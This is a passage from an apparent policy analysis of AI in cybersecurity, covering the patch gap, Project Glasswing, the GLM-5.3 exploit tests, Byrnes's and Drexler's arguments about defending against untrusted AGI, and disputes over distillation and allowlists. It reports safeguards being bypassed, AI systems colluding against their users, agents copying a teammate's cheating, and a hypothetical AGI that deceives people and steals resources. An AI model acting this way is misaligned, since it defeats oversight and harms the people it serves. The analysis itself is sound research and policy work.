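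The formula also leaves out that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) call the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users the *patch gap*. They tested the danger on Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes code changes before it sends out the finished update. GLM-5.3 used those changes to build attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who loaded the attacker's web page.

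GLM-5.3 didn't have to discover these flaws, because the fixes revealed them. An attacker who can learn about flaws from their fixes doesn't need to wait for open-weight models to catch up at finding them, so finding flaws first helps defenders little unless the fixes reach users quickly. Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September 2026, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Mozilla also restricts access to its reports on fixed security flaws until most users have updated, but that doesn't hide the changed code.

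### Project Glasswing

The largest test of the head start so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could build complete attacks on software without human help. Anthropic reports that in one set of tests, it worked from 21 security patches for the core of Windows and produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Axios reports that the first demonstration of a flaw took 31 minutes.

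Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure critical software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". OpenAI announced a similar restriction in September for the strongest hacking abilities of a forthcoming model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

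*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), says that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Glasswing began, and Fasano and colleagues write that it too can build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing open-weight rivals as dangerous, though the American government's testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

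The figure of 10,000 flaws is hard to interpret because some of the flaws may not have been fixed yet, and users may not have installed the fixes that exist. It is also unclear how many of the flaws defenders could have found without Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished the ability to find a flaw from the ability to build an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw in an attack.

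Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend on exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may reflect extra spending. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

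Two cases support that suspicion. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. The start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's ability. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but the result suggests that open-weight models may be less far behind at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

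Epoch AI concluded that Mythos helped mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. That is useful because people have to check each report before they fix anything. But if older, cheaper models can find most of the flaws, attackers can find them too. Defenders would then need money and staff for repairs at least as much as early access to the newest model.

The shortage of staff became visible in October 2026, when so many critical flaws came to light that people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that emergency security teams were strained. Lambert thinks more people are probably now working to find and patch flaws, and takes the strain as a sign that the system is working. We would also expect disclosures to rise if attackers were finding more flaws, so the number of disclosures alone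 can't show which side is gaining.

### Proofs and new cryptography

Defenders lose their head start when open-weight models catch up, but some repairs keep working however good the attacker's model becomes. In *formal verification*, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and software checks every step. Language models that write proofs could make this practical for more programs.

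Each proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error would not show that it checks passwords correctly. Such proofs also wouldn't have stopped EvilTokens, because its customers tricked people into using a login method that worked as designed. Within those limits, a proof still rules out a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has found yet.

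Weaknesses in cryptography are much harder to repair than ordinary bugs, because thousands of programs rely on the same mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say the weaknesses affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet but are not an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first and have not published their methods or named the algorithms.

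The remedy is to move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers, but the two companies say the new weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both have brought forward their own move by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The announcement is good evidence that testing a model before release can reveal a serious weakness in time to warn people. It can't show that the companies were first, since another laboratory or a government may have made the same discovery and kept quiet. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

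The time available may also be short. If open-weight models gained the same ability six months after the announcement, they would have it in June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish. Most organisations will probably take longer. If they took two years on average, 78% of systems would still be exposed after six months, according to the formula above. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as digital signatures, no later change can protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

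A weakness does far less damage if it is found before anyone depends on the algorithm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system uses. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is choosing its new algorithms now. He said this would not hold if AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on.

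### Byrnes's argument

Even if defenders stay ahead of today's open-weight models, they might not be able to contain much more powerful systems. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2022) makes this argument about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that could do nearly any intellectual work that people can. He argues that even if careful developers build a well-behaved AGI first, it could still fail to protect the world from a dangerous one that somebody else builds later.

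One premise is that attacking can be easier than defending, because a defender has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. If a network has 100 weak points and its owner has a 99% chance of closing each, the chance of closing all of them is only 37%. The defender's odds improve if an attacker has to get past several barriers in a row. Four barriers that each stop 70% of attacks would let through fewer than 1%, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason.

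The evidence from software only partly supports this premise. Software makers can search their own code before an attacker does, and one fix can protect millions of users. But attackers benefit from the patch gap and from falling prices. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with similar closed models.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because the same defence may work for every organisation that installs it, but many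 will install it late.

Byrnes's second premise is that people may not trust a well-behaved AGI enough to let it defend them. To stop a fast attack, the AGI might need access to power grids and private networks, and permission to act without waiting for approval of each step. Its owners couldn't be sure of its aims, so they might reasonably refuse to grant these, just as people might not dare to release a hunter/killer AI. The attack on Hugging Face makes such caution look sensible, since the attacking agents belonged to a leading developer.

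So far, AI has helped defenders mostly with work that requires little trust because the results can be checked. A programmer can test a proposed patch, and a proof checker will reject a false step whoever wrote it. This is encouraging for software maintenance, but it provides little evidence about whether people would, or should, let an AI take over a network during an emergency, when nobody has time to check its work.

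Byrnes's remaining worry about the defender is its limited resources. A dangerous AGI could steal money and computing power, deceive people and break into their machines, while a law-abiding defender could not. The same legal limits already hamper patching. Companies are not allowed to break into a stranger's computer to install a fix, and even the FBI left the flaws unrepaired when it removed backdoors from email servers. The average patching time therefore depends on millions of owners, many of whom don't know they have a problem.

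Defenders who obey the law have advantages too. They can rent whole data centres openly, hire staff, warn the public and ask a court to seize an attacker's servers. These advantages help most against an attacker who commits obvious crimes. An AI that gained influence by legal means, such as running profitable companies and persuading officials, would give the police no grounds to intervene.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, let a friendly AGI defend them without keeping the power to correct it, or build a huge defence system after a catastrophe convinces everyone it is needed. Byrnes doubts that anyone would carry these out successfully.

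### Checks and coalitions

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that people can use powerful AI without having to trust it. He proposes dividing the work among many systems. Some would suggest plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, and specialised agents would carry out the steps while further systems monitored them. No single system would need to be trustworthy, as long as the systems didn't secretly cooperate against their users.

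Drexler argues that designers can make such collusion difficult by using many systems with different training and opposing goals, limiting how the systems communicate, and arranging the work so that a single honest critic can expose a deception. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a teammate's cheating less often when an AI reviewer had rejected it, which suggests that such critics help.

The proposal addresses the worry about trust better than the worry about speed. Producing competing proposals and having people choose among them takes time, which a company has when it is redesigning its software but may not have when an attack is spreading. Drexler also agrees with Byrnes that well-behaved AI isn't enough, because someone careless or malicious can still build a dangerous system, so safety also requires what Drexler calls "stable defense".

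Karnofsky argues that if careful companies and governments work together, rather than leaving defence to one company with one AI, they may have far more money, computing power and skilled people than careless ones. They could then keep their lead by using safe systems to help develop the next generation.

Some cooperation of this kind already exists. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned of a "limited window" for strengthening defences and called for collective action. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies promised to help others change their cryptography. These are statements of intent, and the companies slowest to patch their systems are rarely among the signatories.

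Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree partly about how complete the defence has to be. A coalition that stopped 99% of cyberattacks would be a great success, because society can survive the rest. But if a single attack could kill most people, stopping 99% of them might not be enough. Karnofsky accepts that the coalition may fall short and that governments might then have to suppress dangerous projects, by force if necessary. In that case, the two positions are fairly similar.

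### Where the software evidence doesn't apply

How often a defence can be allowed to fail and how much a head start is worth both depend on the kind of attack. The evidence from Glasswing and the cryptography announcement bears on whether software is easier to attack than to defend, how far people have to trust an AI that repairs code, and how much the law slows patching. Because that evidence concerns software, we can learn almost nothing from it about biological weapons.

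A software maker can copy a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine against a new pathogen has to be developed, tested, manufactured and then given to people one by one. Finding a weakness first is also less useful in biology. Defenders can remove a software bug once they find it, but discovering how to make a more dangerous virus leaves everyone as vulnerable as before and creates a recipe that might leak.

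A head start could still help if governments used it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks and prepare vaccine factories. But these measures would take years to put in place, and the lag estimates from hacking tests don't show how long defenders have. AISI warns that its results don't carry over to other abilities.

Fraud and political manipulation raise a different problem because they exploit weaknesses in people's judgement, which nobody can patch. Banks can delay suspicious payments and employers can require a second approval, which limits the damage when someone believes a false message.

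Several imperfect defences can add up to a strong one if an attacker has to defeat them all, but defences in separate fields don't combine in this way. An attacker who could cause a catastrophe with a pathogen wouldn't need to break into a power grid, so even perfect software security would help against a biological attack only indirectly, for example by keeping hackers out of the systems that screen DNA orders.

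## Checking whether the policing entrenches large AI companies

Many of these defences depend on a few companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make the best models for recognising machine-written text and attacking software, and Cloudflare checks agents' signatures for many websites. Some of these companies also sell products that compete with the systems they would police, so the policing could protect them from competition even if nobody intends it to.

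Policing *entrenches* the leading companies when it holds rivals back more than the harm they do justifies. A rival that loses customers because it helps criminals is not an example of this. Showing entrenchment requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the policing, and hardly anyone has done so.

### Compliance costs

Complying with a duty to watermark, register or test a model costs about the same however much money the model makes. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, that is 0.002% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for a start-up earning $1 million. A volunteer who gives away a fine-tuned model has no revenue to cover the cost.

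The best evidence that policing entrenches large companies comes from privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites cut their use of such suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

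Nobody seems to have measured how marking or registration duties affect open-weight developers. China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and its regulator had registered 346 by the end of March 2025. Chinese developers have since released many of the strongest open-weight models, so registration clearly doesn't prevent a thriving open-weight sector. But the duty applies mainly to public services rather than published weights, and the count excludes anyone who gave up on registering.

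Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small developers, as California did by exempting less widely used systems from its marking law. The EU's AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is lower for small companies and whichever is higher for large ones. Exemptions also carry a risk, since a small developer can produce a harmful model.

### Lists of permitted agents

A platform that keeps an allowlist can turn an agent away for commercial reasons as easily as for security reasons. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' bans. Cloudflare judged the accusation itself and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that it was fetching pages for users who had asked for them, and that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic.

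Later that month Cloudflare introduced a category of "signed agents". Critics called this gatekeeping. Anyone can publish a signing key, but an agent's developer has to apply to Cloudflare for a place on its list, and Cloudflare filters traffic for so many websites that a refusal could matter a great deal. But the first agents listed came from start-ups such as Browserbase and Anchor Browser as well as from OpenAI, and website owners can override the list with their own rules.

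The conflict of interest is greater when the platform has its own agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, arguing that the agent should identify itself and respect Amazon's decision on whether to allow it. Perplexity called this bullying. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing what is using its customers' accounts, but it also offers a shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from advertisements that an agent may skip. Requiring agents to identify themselves would serve the legitimate interest, while letting Amazon refuse any agent, however well it behaves, would also protect Rufus and its advertising revenue from competition.

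### Detectors and keys that belong to a rival

A company that owns a detector knows its own models best, so it may judge them more accurately than other developers' models. If the detector relies on a secret key, outsiders can't check the result. There is little published evidence that any company has deliberately biased a detector against competitors, but secrecy would make such bias hard to discover.

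A dispute in July 2026 shows the difficulty. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had found traces of American models' watermarks in Chinese models. He promised an investigation and did not rule out sanctions if it found theft, according to 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

Such a finding is technically possible, since a model trained to imitate a watermarked one can pick up the mark. But people post machine-written text on the web, and a developer who trains on web pages may take in some marked text without ever having approached the company that made it. A trace therefore wouldn't show how the marked text got into the training data. To test the claim, an examiner would need the watermark key, the suspect model, and several models of a similar age that nobody suspects. If the unsuspected models showed the same traces, the web would be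 the more likely source.

Open weights make this kind of check easier, because the examiner can generate all the text the test requires without the accused developer's help. The examiner still needs the key, which the accuser's side controls.

### Early access for chosen partners

When a developer gives a few organisations early use of a strong defensive model, they can secure their products sooner than their competitors. The clearest case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A small security company that competes with CrowdStrike had to use weaker models.

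The choice had a reasonable purpose, since a fix to Windows protects far more people than a fix to a start-up's product. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports widely used free software, was also a partner. The advantage was probably brief, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 followed about four months later. But if the same partners get each new model first, they could stay ahead permanently.

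### Accusations of illicit distillation

A leading company can also use its detection systems to accuse a rival. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to how the three companies had allegedly obtained the answers. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

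The accusations grew over the year. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories:

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
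| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No comparable figure |

The September report also accused Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. It said that DeepSeek had done the same with selected users, and that some requests contained passwords and other sensitive material.

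#### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with "high confidence". In February it cited matching internet addresses, details attached to the requests, shared infrastructure, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. This is much better evidence than a resemblance between two models' answers, which could have many causes.

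Outsiders can't examine the records behind Anthropic's report. Attributing the traffic to particular companies is also hard because the laboratories reached Claude through resellers that served many customers. Anthropic reports that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and that one reseller mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. The total for each company therefore depends on how Anthropic divided up the traffic.

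The number of exchanges a distillation campaign collected doesn't show how much the model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a substantial benefit plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from distillation rather than the developers' own work.

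Outsiders could have tested one of the claims, that Kimi's service was returning Claude's answers. The fingerprinting methods used to catch dishonest resellers might have detected Claude's answers there. They would have worked less well on DeepSeek, which allegedly redirected only some users of certain coding tools. An auditor using a different tool would have seen nothing wrong. Auditors also have to run such a test while the redirection is going on, or use answers that customers saved at the time.

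#### What the accused say

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a Chinese company's research institute, who described the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

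China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply on 9 September, the day before Anthropic's longer report. It was answering an advisory in which three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), also in the *Global Times*, the ministry called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. This defends distillation in general but doesn't address the fake accounts or the customers whose requests allegedly went to Claude without their knowledge.

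The second of those allegations apparently worried another part of the Chinese government. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the internet regulator began investigating both companies after Anthropic's report. The investigation isn't a finding of guilt, but it shows that Chinese officials did not dismiss everything Anthropic had said, and that a company's accusation can get its rivals into trouble with their own regulators.

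#### The dispute over Kimi K3

The accusation with the weakest public support came from the White House. In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). About a week earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier.

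Several AI experts called the US accusation of IP theft against Moonshot "political" or "reckless" and noted that copyright doesn't cover a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also doubted that distillation alone could produce such a model so quickly.

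The 15-day argument is weaker than it looks. According to 华侨网, Fable became available *again* on 1 July, so Moonshot might have had access earlier. A developer can also add distilled data late in training. But there is little support for Kratsios's version in Anthropic's report. Anthropic reported that, in Moonshot's case, the redirected requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. So Moonshot may well have distilled Claude on a large scale even if the claim about Fable was wrong or exaggerated.

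#### Whether the accusations helped Anthropic

Anthropic stood to gain from the accusations. It competes with the companies it accused, and it used the February announcement to argue for restrictions it already supported on selling advanced chips to China. The accusations also came while the US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. But K3's quality and low price had alarmed Washington anyway, so it is hard to say how much the accusations added.

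Seven months of accusations don't seem to have put customers off Chinese models. Chen and Li cite figures from the marketplace OpenRouter showing that, as of early September, developers there had used Chinese models more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. These developers can easily switch models and care a lot about price, so banks or government departments may have reacted differently.

Opening accounts with stolen cards harms the cards' owners, and redirecting private requests harms the customers who sent them, so the case against either doesn't depend on protecting Anthropic. Training a model on a competitor's answers mainly harms the competitor, so a government that punishes it should have to explain why the public benefits. Anthropic argues that a distilled model gains dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. If that is the reason, regulators could test the finished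 model for those abilities without asking where it learned them.

### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights mainly argue that the added danger is often small, that open models keep the market competitive, and that outsiders can examine them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the argument about danger in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They say critics should measure *marginal risk*, the risk an open model adds compared with closed models or ordinary tools such as search engines. To do this, an analyst identifies a threat, works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it, and then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The analyst also asks how easily defenders could adapt and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues found that most existing studies of misuse left out some of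 these steps.

EvilTokens is a good test of this approach. The gang behind it used both Llama and a closed OpenAI service, and it got into accounts with a login trick that needed no AI. Llama's marginal contribution was the help that a closed provider would have refused or cut off, and that help may have been small until somebody noticed the gang.

The estimate has to change as models improve. A model that can build working attacks from published security fixes adds much more to a criminal's abilities than one that reads emails. Comparing each new release only with the last one can also mislead, because ten small increases can add up to a large one even if no single release seems to add much.

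The competition argument became prominent in July 2026, when nearly 200 American start-ups and other organisations, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked the government not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They wrote that losing these models would act as a "tax on intelligence" (IT之家, 2026, *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型*). A ban would raise American companies' costs while foreign competitors kept using the same models. Suhail Doshi, who founded one of the affected companies, predicted that hundreds would fail at once.

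These start-ups have an obvious interest in cheap models, and Doshi's prediction is a guess, but they do depend on those models. 华侨网 reports that, by OpenRouter's figures, Chinese models handled nearly 60% of the text that American companies processed through its marketplace.

Large companies were on both sides. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 others warned that "premature restrictions" on open weights would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when models are cheap and plentiful, while a company that sells access to a closed model loses customers to open-weight ones. Policing that discourages open weights would therefore entrench some large companies at the expense of others.

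环球网's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that openness makes AI safer because outside researchers can examine models, find flaws and build defences. He also said that a world with only one model would be extremely fragile. Much of the research on watermarks and fingerprints supports the point about outside researchers, since it required models they were free to alter. Defenders can also keep using an open model when a closed provider suspends an account or withdraws a product.

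### The case for policing

Supporters of policing can accept most of this, but they reply that detecting misuse after release is a much milder restriction than preventing the release. A ban takes the model away from everyone, including hospitals, hobbyists and start-ups, whereas seizing the gang's websites lets everyone else keep using it. The start-ups asked for something similar. Harry Godfrey, who runs the association that sent their letter, wanted the government to use a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer. Such targeting requires some way to tell misusers from other users.

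Policing may even protect open weights. If nobody can find or stop the people who misuse them, a serious attack could frighten a government into banning open weights. Small organisations also stand to gain from shared defences. Unlike a large bank, a village clinic can't afford its own security team and relies on whatever protection its email provider and cloud company provide.

These are good arguments for acting against harmful deployments, but they are a much weaker defence of allowlists. If the main cloud companies, app stores and website filters all refused unapproved systems, the result would be close to a ban that no legislature had voted for, because people could download an open-weight model but do very little with it.

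Detection can also lead to a ban instead of replacing one. In July 2026 officials used claims about distillation and watermarks to justify threatening the developers with sanctions. Those claims came from methods meant to identify particular wrongdoers, but the restrictions under discussion would have affected everyone who used the models. So policing is milder than a ban only if its results lead to action against the deployment that did the harm.

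### The antitrust risk when competitors cooperate

Much of this policing requires competitors to work together, which can expose them to antitrust claims. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development and that this made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

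The alleged agreement happened mostly in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety, and leaders of the other three companies expressed support the same day. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* quotes the complaint's central phrase in its title. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

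Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement, and several people praising the same essay may not amount to one. If they do prove it, good intentions may be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous,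 but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. This resembles the warnings that security companies have exchanged for years, provided each recipient decides for itself how to respond. If the recipients agree to cut off a named developer, the arrangement starts to look like a boycott of a competitor.

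The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats, but it did not permit boycotts. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so companies can't assume that the protection will last. It is also debatable whether a list of suspected distillers counts as information about a cyber threat. An antitrust waiver for policing should therefore specify which information competitors may share and let each company decide for itself whom to serve.

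### Safeguards

#### Non-profit laboratories

Bengio designed the network of non-profit defensive laboratories partly to prevent this kind of entrenchment. Strong international and democratic governance would keep economic, political and military power from concentrating. A laboratory with no product to sell would also have no commercial reason to condemn a rival's model.

A coalition of democracies would still not look neutral to a Chinese developer, which matters most in cases like the distillation dispute. The laboratories would also need models as good as the leading companies' own, which would require either a very large budget or help from those companies. An independent examiner that depends on those companies' goodwill can lose access when it is most needed, and public bodies already have this problem. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give its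 latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

#### Shared identity standards

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that governments, standards bodies, agent providers and the operators of critical infrastructure agree on compatible credentials before competing private schemes become established. Once thousands of websites accept only one company's credentials, that company can charge for them or refuse to issue them, and its customers will find it expensive to leave. With a common standard, a start-up could get a credential from any of several issuers and use it wherever the standard is accepted.

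A standard can favour the people who write it, and employees of Cloudflare and Google are writing Web Bot Auth, one of the main candidate standards. No technical standard can stop a website from accepting only the agents it likes, so the rules for getting onto a list of approved agents need as much attention as the credential's format. A fair list would publish its criteria, decide within a fixed time and give reasons for a refusal.

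#### Independent detectors and equal error rates

An independent body could hold watermark keys and run detectors for everyone. It would have no models of its own to favour, but it might still have to buy the best detectors from Google or OpenAI. It could reduce that dependence by using several suppliers and testing each one's detector on the others' models.

Such tests should report errors separately for each developer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent users of one company's models and 2% of another's. An auditor would need about 2,300 innocent cases for each company to have an 80% chance of noticing that difference at the usual 5% significance level. An auditor could collect that many for each of ten large developers but not for each of thousands of small ones, so the small ones would have to be grouped together.

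Even when error rates are equal across developers, alarms can differ in reliability, because people may misuse one developer's models more often than another's. A platform that noticed this might start treating the developer's name as evidence of misuse. It would then punish honest users for what other people did with the same model.

#### Outside appeal

An accused developer needs someone other than the accuser to hear its case. For a dispute between companies in one country, that could be a court or a regulator. No existing body has both the trust of the American and Chinese governments and the technical staff to judge a distillation claim. The parties could agree on an examiner for a single case, who would see the accuser's records in confidence and publish only a conclusion. Neither side is likely to volunteer, because the accuser would have to show its customers' data to an outsider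 and the accused would have to accept the result.

### A checklist, applied to the distillation claims

These questions can be put to any scheme for policing AI. The answers concern Anthropic's actions against distillation from February to September 2026:

| Question | Answer for Anthropic's actions |
|---|---|
| Does the accuser compete with the accused? | Yes. US agencies made similar accusations, but they also want to preserve America's lead. |
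| Who suffers the harm? | Partly Anthropic, and partly people whose cards, keys or private requests were allegedly misused. |
| Can outsiders check the evidence? | Only in part. Anthropic describes its methods and gives totals, but the records are private. |
| Do the same rules apply to everyone? | Doubtful. All seven laboratories in the September report are Chinese, and China says American companies distil its models too. |
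| Does the penalty fall only on those responsible? | Banning fraudulent accounts mostly does. A ban on Chinese models would also hit start-ups that did nothing wrong. |
| Can the accused appeal to somebody neutral? | No suitable body exists. |
| Has competition suffered? | Not visibly on OpenRouter by early September. Other markets may differ. |

This check raises few concerns about Anthropic's account bans, because a company may refuse service to customers who lie about who they are, and a mistaken ban is easy to reverse. It raises more concerns about the public accusations, because governments can act on them and nobody outside Anthropic can test them. Anthropic could do much to fix this by letting an examiner it doesn't pay inspect a random sample of the exchanges it attributes to each laboratory, and by publishing the share the examiner could confirm.
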